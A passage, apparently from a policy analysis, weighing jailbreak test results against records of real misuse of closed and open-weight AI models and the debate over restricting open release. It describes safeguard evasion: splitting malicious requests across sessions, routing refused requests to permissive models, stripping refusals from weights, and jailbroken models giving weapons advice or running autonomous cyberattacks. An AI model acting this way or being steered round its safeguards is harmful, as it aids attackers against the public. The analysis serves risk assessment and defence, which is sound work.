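| Attacker | Can retrain the model | Developer or operator can filter answers | Developer or operator can cut off access |
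|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using a company's chatbot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a downloaded copy | Yes | No | No |
| Thief with a closed model's weights | Yes | No | No |

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do everything with them that anyone can do with an open-weight model. The result might be worse, because a developer that relies on filters around its model has less reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and because the strongest closed models are still some months ahead of the open-weight ones. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering training data for closed models too, because the safeguards around those models sometimes fail.

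A thief still has to get past the developer's security, and may prefer to keep the copy secret. An open-weight release gives everyone the same access at once. The possibility of theft is a good reason to protect closed weights and to test what the models could do without their safeguards, but it makes the two kinds of release equivalent only if the developer fails to keep the weights safe.

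## Records of actual misuse and trials of practical help

Attack success rates in tests would predict harm if real offenders sent similar requests, succeeded about as often, and could then do something they couldn't otherwise have done. None of the studies so far compares models' attack success rates with how often people misuse them. The available evidence comes from records of misuse and trials of how much a model helps.

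Taken at face value, the records are misleading about which models resist attack. In Cisco's test of closed models, multi-turn attacks on the five Claude models succeeded only 11% to 17% of the time, yet Claude features in some of the best-documented cases of misuse. The most likely reason is that Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

### Misuse of closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic first noticed in mid-September 2025 and suspects was sponsored by a state. The attackers used AI to carry out attacks autonomously instead of only to advise a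 human hacker.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show which kinds of misuse are common.

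A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The total includes only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and it does not equal the number of offenders. One group of Russian drone developers had nine accounts, and one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

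Some of the 2026 cases resemble the multi-turn attacks in Cisco's tests. An Iranian user building spying software made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Claude's safeguards worked less consistently when he later split the work into harmless-looking pieces across smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets also divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose.

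In the tests, each attack takes place in one conversation, but an attacker can also spread the pieces over separate sessions. The model may then have no history to examine, and only someone who monitors the account can connect the pieces. A model could therefore resist every multi-turn attack in a test and still help with such a project.

Other cases needed no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio that advertised its service as fully human used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like an ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. A test containing only openly harmful requests would miss this kind of misuse.

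### The biological cases of September 2026

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they intended harm. Such research can also lead to vaccines and medicines.

| Subject of the research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests that Anthropic first noticed |
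| Bird flu | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | Left the work largely unhindered |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Both the content and the plan to do the work at a military research institute worried Anthropic. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

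The platform's developer also routed biology requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Anthropic does not specify whether any of these models had open weights. A user refused by one model can thus continue the project with another, which limits what one model's low attack success rate can achieve. The refusal can still reduce the help the user gets. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical.

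Anthropic deliberately left the venom and toxin work largely unblocked, because its classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. An attack success rate would not capture these cases, since the researchers had no refusal to overcome.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked scientists are getting around its access controls for research with both peaceful and harmful uses, not that a biological attack is imminent.

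CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* repeated Anthropic's caveat about intent but misapplied another. It reported that the cases provide evidence of the models' capability but can't show that anyone would use that capability for weapons. Anthropic had written this about laboratory evaluations, and published the cases because evaluations can't provide evidence of real use.

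### Criminal use of open-weight models

DeepSeek's models appear in several reports of hacking. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used them against organisations in Asia. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

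According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. This compares attacks before and after the groups began using AI, so other changes over the same period could also have contributed.

These reports show that attackers used open-weight models, but not that they needed the weights. DeepSeek also runs its models as an online service. If the hackers used that service instead of running their own copies, they had much the same access as someone who misuses a closed model.

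Cybercriminals' own conversations suggest more limited misuse. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums and groups, found surprisingly little discussion of anyone actively using "Dark AI", models sold as free of safeguards. Since early 2024, talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced talk of Dark AI. Forum users have become frustrated with jailbreaking too, because new methods are hard to find and usually work for only a few days or a week. Many report that DeepSeek has lighter safeguards than the American models.

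The researchers conclude that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale. This is the most direct evidence that resistance to jailbreaks matters outside tests. It also suggests why high success rates in tests may not carry over to a closed service, where the operator can block a method once it becomes known. Skilled criminals may not discuss their work on forums, though, so the study is better evidence about beginners than about them.

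### Counting models, downloads and servers

Several surveys measure the availability of models without safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also studied Hugging Face, along with AI applications and underground forums.

Two other surveys looked for computers running Ollama, a free program that lets people run models on their own machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and Censys's *Ollama Drama* gives a separate count.

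| Survey | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original models from which someone deliberately removed the refusals |
| 10a Labs | 8,164 | Compressed copies of such models |
| 10a Labs | 1,643 | GitHub applications that use or recommend such a model |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Ollama servers open to the internet at any time during 293 days |
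| Censys | 10,600 | Ollama servers that it identified with high confidence |

None of these figures counts users or crimes. 10a Labs collected models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort them, but no human checked its accuracy. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so the large total partly reflects bulk conversion by a few people. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, but copies made by others can remain available.

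Of the 1,643 applications, 10a Labs classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as usable for either legitimate or harmful purposes. It classified the applications by purpose, so these figures don't show whether anyone has used them to cause harm. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of about seven each. This suggests that most have few followers, although people can use an application without giving it a star.

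The number of uncensored models is also a poor guide to demand. After a new tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command in November 2025, the supply of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. But applications had started to grow months earlier, when such models became easier to install through Ollama.

Download figures also don't show how many people were looking for an uncensored model. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, led by Mistral-7B-v0.1 with over 19 million. That model is an ordinary Mistral release that never had any moderation, so it had no safeguards to remove. People download such models for all kinds of work, and one person or program can download the same model repeatedly.

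Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 of the models they had identified, and all were uncensored, so their method probably makes few false identifications. They also found 52 web applications that ran on such models and 32 listings related to them on three underground forums. These numbers are much smaller than the download counts, but they are closer to evidence of misuse.

The server counts measure exposure. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting to open it to the internet. Once it is open, strangers can use the model without an account, at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use such servers to write spam or phishing messages, but the survey did not measure whether they do.

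The total also depends heavily on the method. More than a third of the 175,108 servers appeared only once in the 293 days, and about 23,000 servers that persisted produced most of the observations. At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, had instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, though the researchers could read only instructions that a server revealed.

### Why known cases do not show which kind people misuse more

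The operator of a closed service can keep records of what people ask, search them for misuse and publish what it finds. As CBS News points out, this oversight helped make the biological disclosure possible. When someone runs a model at home, the developer has no such records. The server surveys also miss private users, because an Ollama server with default settings is not visible from the internet.

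The number of publicly known cases is roughly

known cases = actual cases × share detected × share published.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse closed models and 5,000 misuse open-weight ones. If 10% of the first group and 0.4% of the second become publicly known, the public record will contain 100 cases for closed models and 20 for open-weight ones. Closed models will appear to be misused five times as much as open-weight ones, when they are actually misused a fifth as much. These numbers are invented, and the true difference could go either way. The small number of known cases for open-weight models is not evidence that many more are hidden.

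A case from Mali shows how the bias works. A consultant used Claude to help build a system for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic discovered the project because he had used Claude for the engineering. It banned his account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which ran on local models. If he had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would have had no account to investigate.

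The bias also affects comparisons between closed services. A company that searches carefully and publishes its findings will appear to have more misuse than one that does neither. Some services let customers use a model without having the content of their requests stored, and the platform in the chikungunya case used such an arrangement to hide what its users were doing.

Use of open-weight models can sometimes be monitored. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it. Such a company could keep records, as the operator of a closed service can. Detection therefore depends mainly on whether a model is hosted or run privately.

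Investigators could make a fairer comparison by taking a random sample of cyberattacks and trying to establish which model, if any, the attackers had used. This sample would not depend on which companies keep records. Investigators would still often fail to identify the model, because they can rarely tell from a phishing message what wrote it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a complete record of misuse would not show how much the models had contributed, because some offenders would have succeeded without them. A randomized trial can measure how much difference a model makes.

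*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

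The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. These numbers are too small to show whether models help novices, hinder them or make no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

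Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected, which left the trial too small to detect a moderate effect. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with models did slightly better on the individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

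The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to substantial help. The researchers chose this analysis after the results were in, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial used leading models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so its estimate may be too low for today's models. Anthropic thinks Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but no longer gives that assurance for its current models. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It tested novices, whereas the people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, who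 are better able to recognise a wrong answer.

### Compliance and practical help

Hong and colleagues ran the models with their safety classifiers off, so those filters can't explain why the participants gained so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual skill that text can only describe. A judge in a jailbreak test might have counted many of the models' answers as successes, but a detailed, convincing answer may not enable a beginner to do the work.

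A simple calculation shows what this means for attack success rates. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of completing a task with the internet alone, and a model that answers his questions makes success *u* times as likely. If the model answers with probability *c*, his overall chance is

20% × (1 + *c*(*u* − 1)).

With *u* at 1.4, close to the trial's estimate, raising *c* from 13% to 64% (Cisco's average single-turn and multi-turn rates for open-weight models) increases his chance of success from 21% to 25%. An almost fivefold rise in the attack success rate therefore raises his chance by only about a fifth. If the model quadrupled his chance instead, the same difference in resistance would matter much more, taking him from 28% to 58%.

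A model can also comply with hacking requests without being able to complete them. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports Irregular's tests of the open-weight GLM-5.3. The model refused none of the offensive tasks but completed only three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, even when one success in several attempts was enough. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

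The modest result of the laboratory trial can't be generalized to such attacks, because a person in the trial had to turn the model's answers into work at a bench. A model that operates software can carry out much of an attack itself, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the user's lack of skill is less of an obstacle once the model complies.

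## The policy debate over open release

To get from a jailbreak statistic to a limit on publishing weights, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. Open-weight models are easier to talk into harmful help than closed ones.
2. That ease matters to people who would do harm.
3. The help exceeds what they could get otherwise.
4. Restricting release would prevent it.

The argument requires all four premises to be true of the same attacker. It applies to nobody if the first two are true only of strangers messaging a company's chatbot and the last two only of experts with private copies.

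### The four premises against the evidence

Whether open-weight models are easier to persuade than closed ones depends on which models one compares. In Zhang and colleagues' test of 21 models, the closed models resisted better on average, but the two groups overlapped, and filters may have helped the closed models. A rule aimed at models that give in easily would therefore apply to some closed models and exempt some open ones.

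How easily a model can be jailbroken matters most to people who can only send it text, because people who have the weights can remove its refusals, though beginners may take a little longer. A company can respond to outside attacks on its chatbot by adding a filter or switching to a more resistant model, and neither remedy requires limiting what developers publish.

Evidence on whether the help exceeds what people could get elsewhere varies by subject. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to settle this for biology. In cybersecurity, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack as Kimi K3, but their public versions have safeguards. How much Kimi K3 adds to what attackers can already do therefore depends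 on how often those safeguards stop them.

Whether a restriction would prevent the harm depends on what it bans. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would leave the weights online for everyone else, including criminals. A ban on publishing weights would go further, but an American law would not necessarily bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and no law can recall the copies people already have.

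Restricting open release could still give defenders more time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before open-weight models reach today's leading cyber capabilities. A few extra months would help mainly if companies used them to repair software.

The argument's first two premises, which rely on jailbreak tests, are therefore its weakest, and people can make a better case for restriction without them.

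### How the Kimi jailbreak entered the debate

Mindgard's tests of Moonshot's models show how a jailbreak finding can become an argument about openness. The timeline comes from *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 report based on the BBC's coverage. In July 2026, Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, and published its findings on September 12. According to Mindgard, Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, but CBS News reported that Mindgard had not heard back.

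Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Both companies could be right, because a model might refuse 99 requests out of 100 and still comply after a team has spent a week attacking it. The news reports include neither Moonshot's refusal rate nor a success rate for Mindgard's attack.

Mint points out that the researchers did not establish whether the information about weapons or assassinations would work. Most jailbreak tests also leave open whether a model's compliance would provide practical help, but the question matters more here because the headlines were about biological weapons. Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code and connect to the internet. That risk depends on which computers and tools an operator connects to the model, so closed models can pose it too.

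The bdnews24 report adds that anyone can in theory download Kimi, which some experts say increases the risk of misuse. The concern is reasonable, but the jailbreak is poor evidence for it, because someone with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. The finding matters more to people who use Kimi through a hosted service or build products on it.

Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email. Even an immediate fix would have reached only Moonshot's own service and later downloads, and anyone who already had a copy could have kept using the old version.

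Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. This would not require limiting release, although investigators will find it harder to trace someone who runs a model at home. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits commercially from attention to such findings.

### The case for restricting the most capable models

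The better argument for restricting open release is that once weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them, nobody can monitor their private use, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. All of this is true regardless of how the model behaves in conversation.

A closed model can be withdrawn after release. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the underlying security flaw was. The government could force the withdrawal because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have done so for a model with thousands of private copies.

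Waiting has value because a developer can still publish a closed model later but can't take back one it has published. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model would enable a disaster costing $10 billion, and that publishing it now rather than in six months is worth $100 million to its users. The expected cost of publishing now is $200 million, so it is better to wait, provided that six months of testing would reveal the danger. If the chance of disaster is 0.2%, the expected cost is only $20 million, and it is better to publish now.

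These figures are invented, but they show why the argument applies only to open-weight models above some level of capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability and risk that policymakers shouldn't treat them as one category. It recommends tying openness to demonstrated safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes models that might enable severe misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards, from models that might pose major risks however their developers deploy them.

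Some companies' safety policies already contain such thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a framework from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, that allows open release at the lowest of four risk levels. The second level calls for real-time monitoring and access controls, which a developer cannot impose on private copies of a model. A policy that requires monitoring above a certain capability level therefore prevents open release above that level, even if it never mentions weights.

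The threshold is hard to set. One that is too low blocks useful models that add little danger. Any fixed level of capability also becomes cheaper to reach every year, so a restriction that delays a few large developers today may have to cover many small ones later.

### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that publishing a model's weights lets more people decide what behaviour is acceptable, and supports innovation, science, transparency and competition. The paper qualifies most of these benefits. For example, researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their source also need the training data, and open weights do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

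Open release directly benefits safety research. Hossain and colleagues could try nine kinds of tampering on 21 models because they had the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Companies that rely on closed models also risk losing access to them, as customers of Fable and Mythos did when those models went offline.

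Defenders can also benefit from open release. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using leading models from commercial services. The analysis required sending real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

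Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to help investigate the attack. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on the company's systems. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, carried out the attack.

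CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 for doing offensive security work when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose. That behaviour was probably also what made the model useful, since it helps investigators as well as attackers.

The incident is good evidence that defenders can need a capable model that they control. It is weaker evidence against delaying the release of the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was some months behind the closed frontier and was still capable enough for the work. Closed providers could also offer verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions. That would prevent the refusals, but investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company. One incident can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, though it also has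 a stake in the debate because its business is built around sharing open models.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 24, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open-weight models. Its immediate causes were the release of Kimi K3 and talk in Washington of measures against Chinese models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land counted 77 three days later. By August 3 it had more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter's full text.

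The signatories first make the economic case that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, since attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

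They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want the law to protect ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and deal with unlawful forms separately.

Two parts of the argument are less convincing. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where many people can find and repair flaws. Users of open-source software usually want the repair, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Nobody can reverse a release of weights, so proof of harm may come too late. It may also be hard to obtain, because crimes committed with private copies leave few records.

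Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, accepts that some of the concern is probably genuine but argues that everyone who has commented has a business interest in preventing a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, gains from lower prices. OpenAI earns its money from closed models, but it may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

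Cisco, the company behind the "2x to 10x" figure, also signed the letter opposing premature restrictions on the kind of model it tested. This position fits its commercial interest in companies that use such models.

### Amodei's response

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a July 27 post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

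Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones for the same three reasons as in the case for restriction. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

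He instead proposes that the US keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence of how long a defence takes.

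This disagreement about attack and defence is the most important one in the debate, and the answer may differ between fields. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it, so a model that finds flaws could help defenders a great deal. Vaccinating a population takes longer. Hugging Face's experience therefore supports the signatories on cybersecurity but has little bearing on Amodei's example.

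Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails its test. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its filters block most harmful requests. An open-weight model with the same knowledge would fail if the testers assumed, correctly, that anyone who has the weights can remove its refusals. Mandatory testing could therefore stop the most capable open-weight releases without a ban on open release. Amodei leaves room for a different outcome, since he wants to use the tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and mentions research that might make them safer.

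Anthropic has a clear commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models at premium prices and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and that it was preparing to go public. The testing rule would also apply to Anthropic, but a large company with a safety staff can bear the cost more easily than a small one.

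Neither the letter nor Amodei's post cites an attack success rate. The dispute is about capability, control and competition, which jailbreak tests do not measure.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to make such disputes more precise. They ask how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search, a quantity they call marginal risk. Their test has six steps:

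1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. It adds that an incomplete study may still be right but can't establish an increase in risk on its own.

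Under this test, the marginal risk was judged low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because hackers had used other automated tools for years. It was judged considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had already produced large numbers of these images, and non-experts could use the models far more easily than older editing software.

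The first of these judgments is out of date. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically. By 2026, hackers had reportedly used DeepSeek's models to exploit flaws, though perhaps through the company's online service, and Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack. Repeating the six steps today could well give a different result.

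By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described high-level agreement that people should judge the risks of openness in this way. But critics object that the result depends on the baseline. An invented example shows how much. Suppose an attacker could complete 30% of some harmful task with a new open-weight model:

| What the attacker could use instead | Share completed | Addition from the new model |
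|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10% | 20 points |
| A closed service with its safeguards on | 14% | 16 points |
| The best earlier open-weight model | 27% | 3 points |

A developer that wants its release to look harmless will choose the baseline in the last row. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises the lack of a shared baseline across companies and warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk build up unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues also described this problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open release only by comparing it with earlier open releases. On this view, closed models are also a poor baseline because their providers can withdraw them quickly.

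The rows of the table apply to different decisions. If only one developer withholds its model, attackers can still use the earlier open-weight model, so withholding prevents only the last three points. A rule that binds every developer from the start could prevent the whole series of releases, so its effect should be measured against a world without such models. The marginal-risk test suits a single company's decision, provided the test uses the best real alternative as its baseline. Governments also need a measure of absolute risk, or a baseline fixed at a certain date.

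Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test does not compare risks with benefits or account for what is lost by not releasing a model, and that it cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, partially exempts open models. Under Article 53, their developers do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, change and share it, and must publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. Developers must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

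The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify multi-turn attacks or fine-tuning tests, so the results of an evaluation can depend heavily on the methods the developer chooses.

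A 2023 US executive order told the Department of Commerce to report on open-weight models. The resulting 2024 report, from the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and recommended monitoring the risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

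A year later, the same administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Forlini. Axios reports that the options included sanctions on Chinese developers accused of illicit distillation. In late July 2026, the government was also finalizing a voluntary process for companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release, though Forlini notes that it was unclear how the administration would enforce it.

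A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. It applies whether or not they publish their weights, and it does not forbid open release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws, including the AI Act and SB 53, affect risk. It says there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly developers can safeguard open-weight models, although filtering the training data shows promise. It also finds that policymakers have little information about how developers test their models or how well different safeguards work.

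### Measures short of a ban

Developers could publish multi-turn attack results when they release a model. This would mainly help companies that build chatbots protect them from outside attackers. It would not affect someone who runs an altered copy of the model at home. The results would be most useful if they came from independent testers using private prompts and included the single-turn success rate, the attack budget, the judge's error rate and which filters were on.

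Tests of what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning address the risk from attackers who modify its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats these tests as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before release matters more because the release is irreversible. But the tests affect attackers only if the developer or a government has decided in advance which results would prevent release. They are also expensive, which is a reason to require them only for the most capable models.

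With staged access, a developer first offers the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 this way eleven days before the weights were due, which left very little time to test the model and act on the results. A longer gap would delay everyone who wants a private copy, including hospitals and researchers, but it would let outside testers report problems while the developer could still change the model.

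Other proposals concern the companies that host or deploy models. Sites that distribute weights could remove versions without refusals. This would make such versions harder for beginners to get, but people could still share copies elsewhere, and some users, such as security investigators, have legitimate reasons to want them. Companies that run models for paying customers could watch for misuse, because they know which models they are running. Companies that build chatbots could be required to add filters. Kapoor and colleagues observe that nobody has clearly divided responsibility for safety between the developers and users of open models. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others.

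| Measure | Outsider messaging a company's chatbot | Beginner with a private copy | Expert who can retrain a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn results at release | Meets better-chosen models and filters | Little effect | No effect |
| Worst-case fine-tuning tests | Little effect | Doesn't get the model if a bad result stops publication | Doesn't get the model if a bad result stops publication |
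| Staged access | May find early flaws already fixed | Has to wait | Has to wait |
| Removal of altered copies | No effect | Has to look elsewhere | No effect |
| Filters and monitoring by hosts and deployers | Fails more often | No effect | No effect |

Only measures that can delay or stop publication affect the expert, and they work only on developers subject to them. If one country requires fine-tuning tests and another doesn't, the expert can download a model from the second. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.
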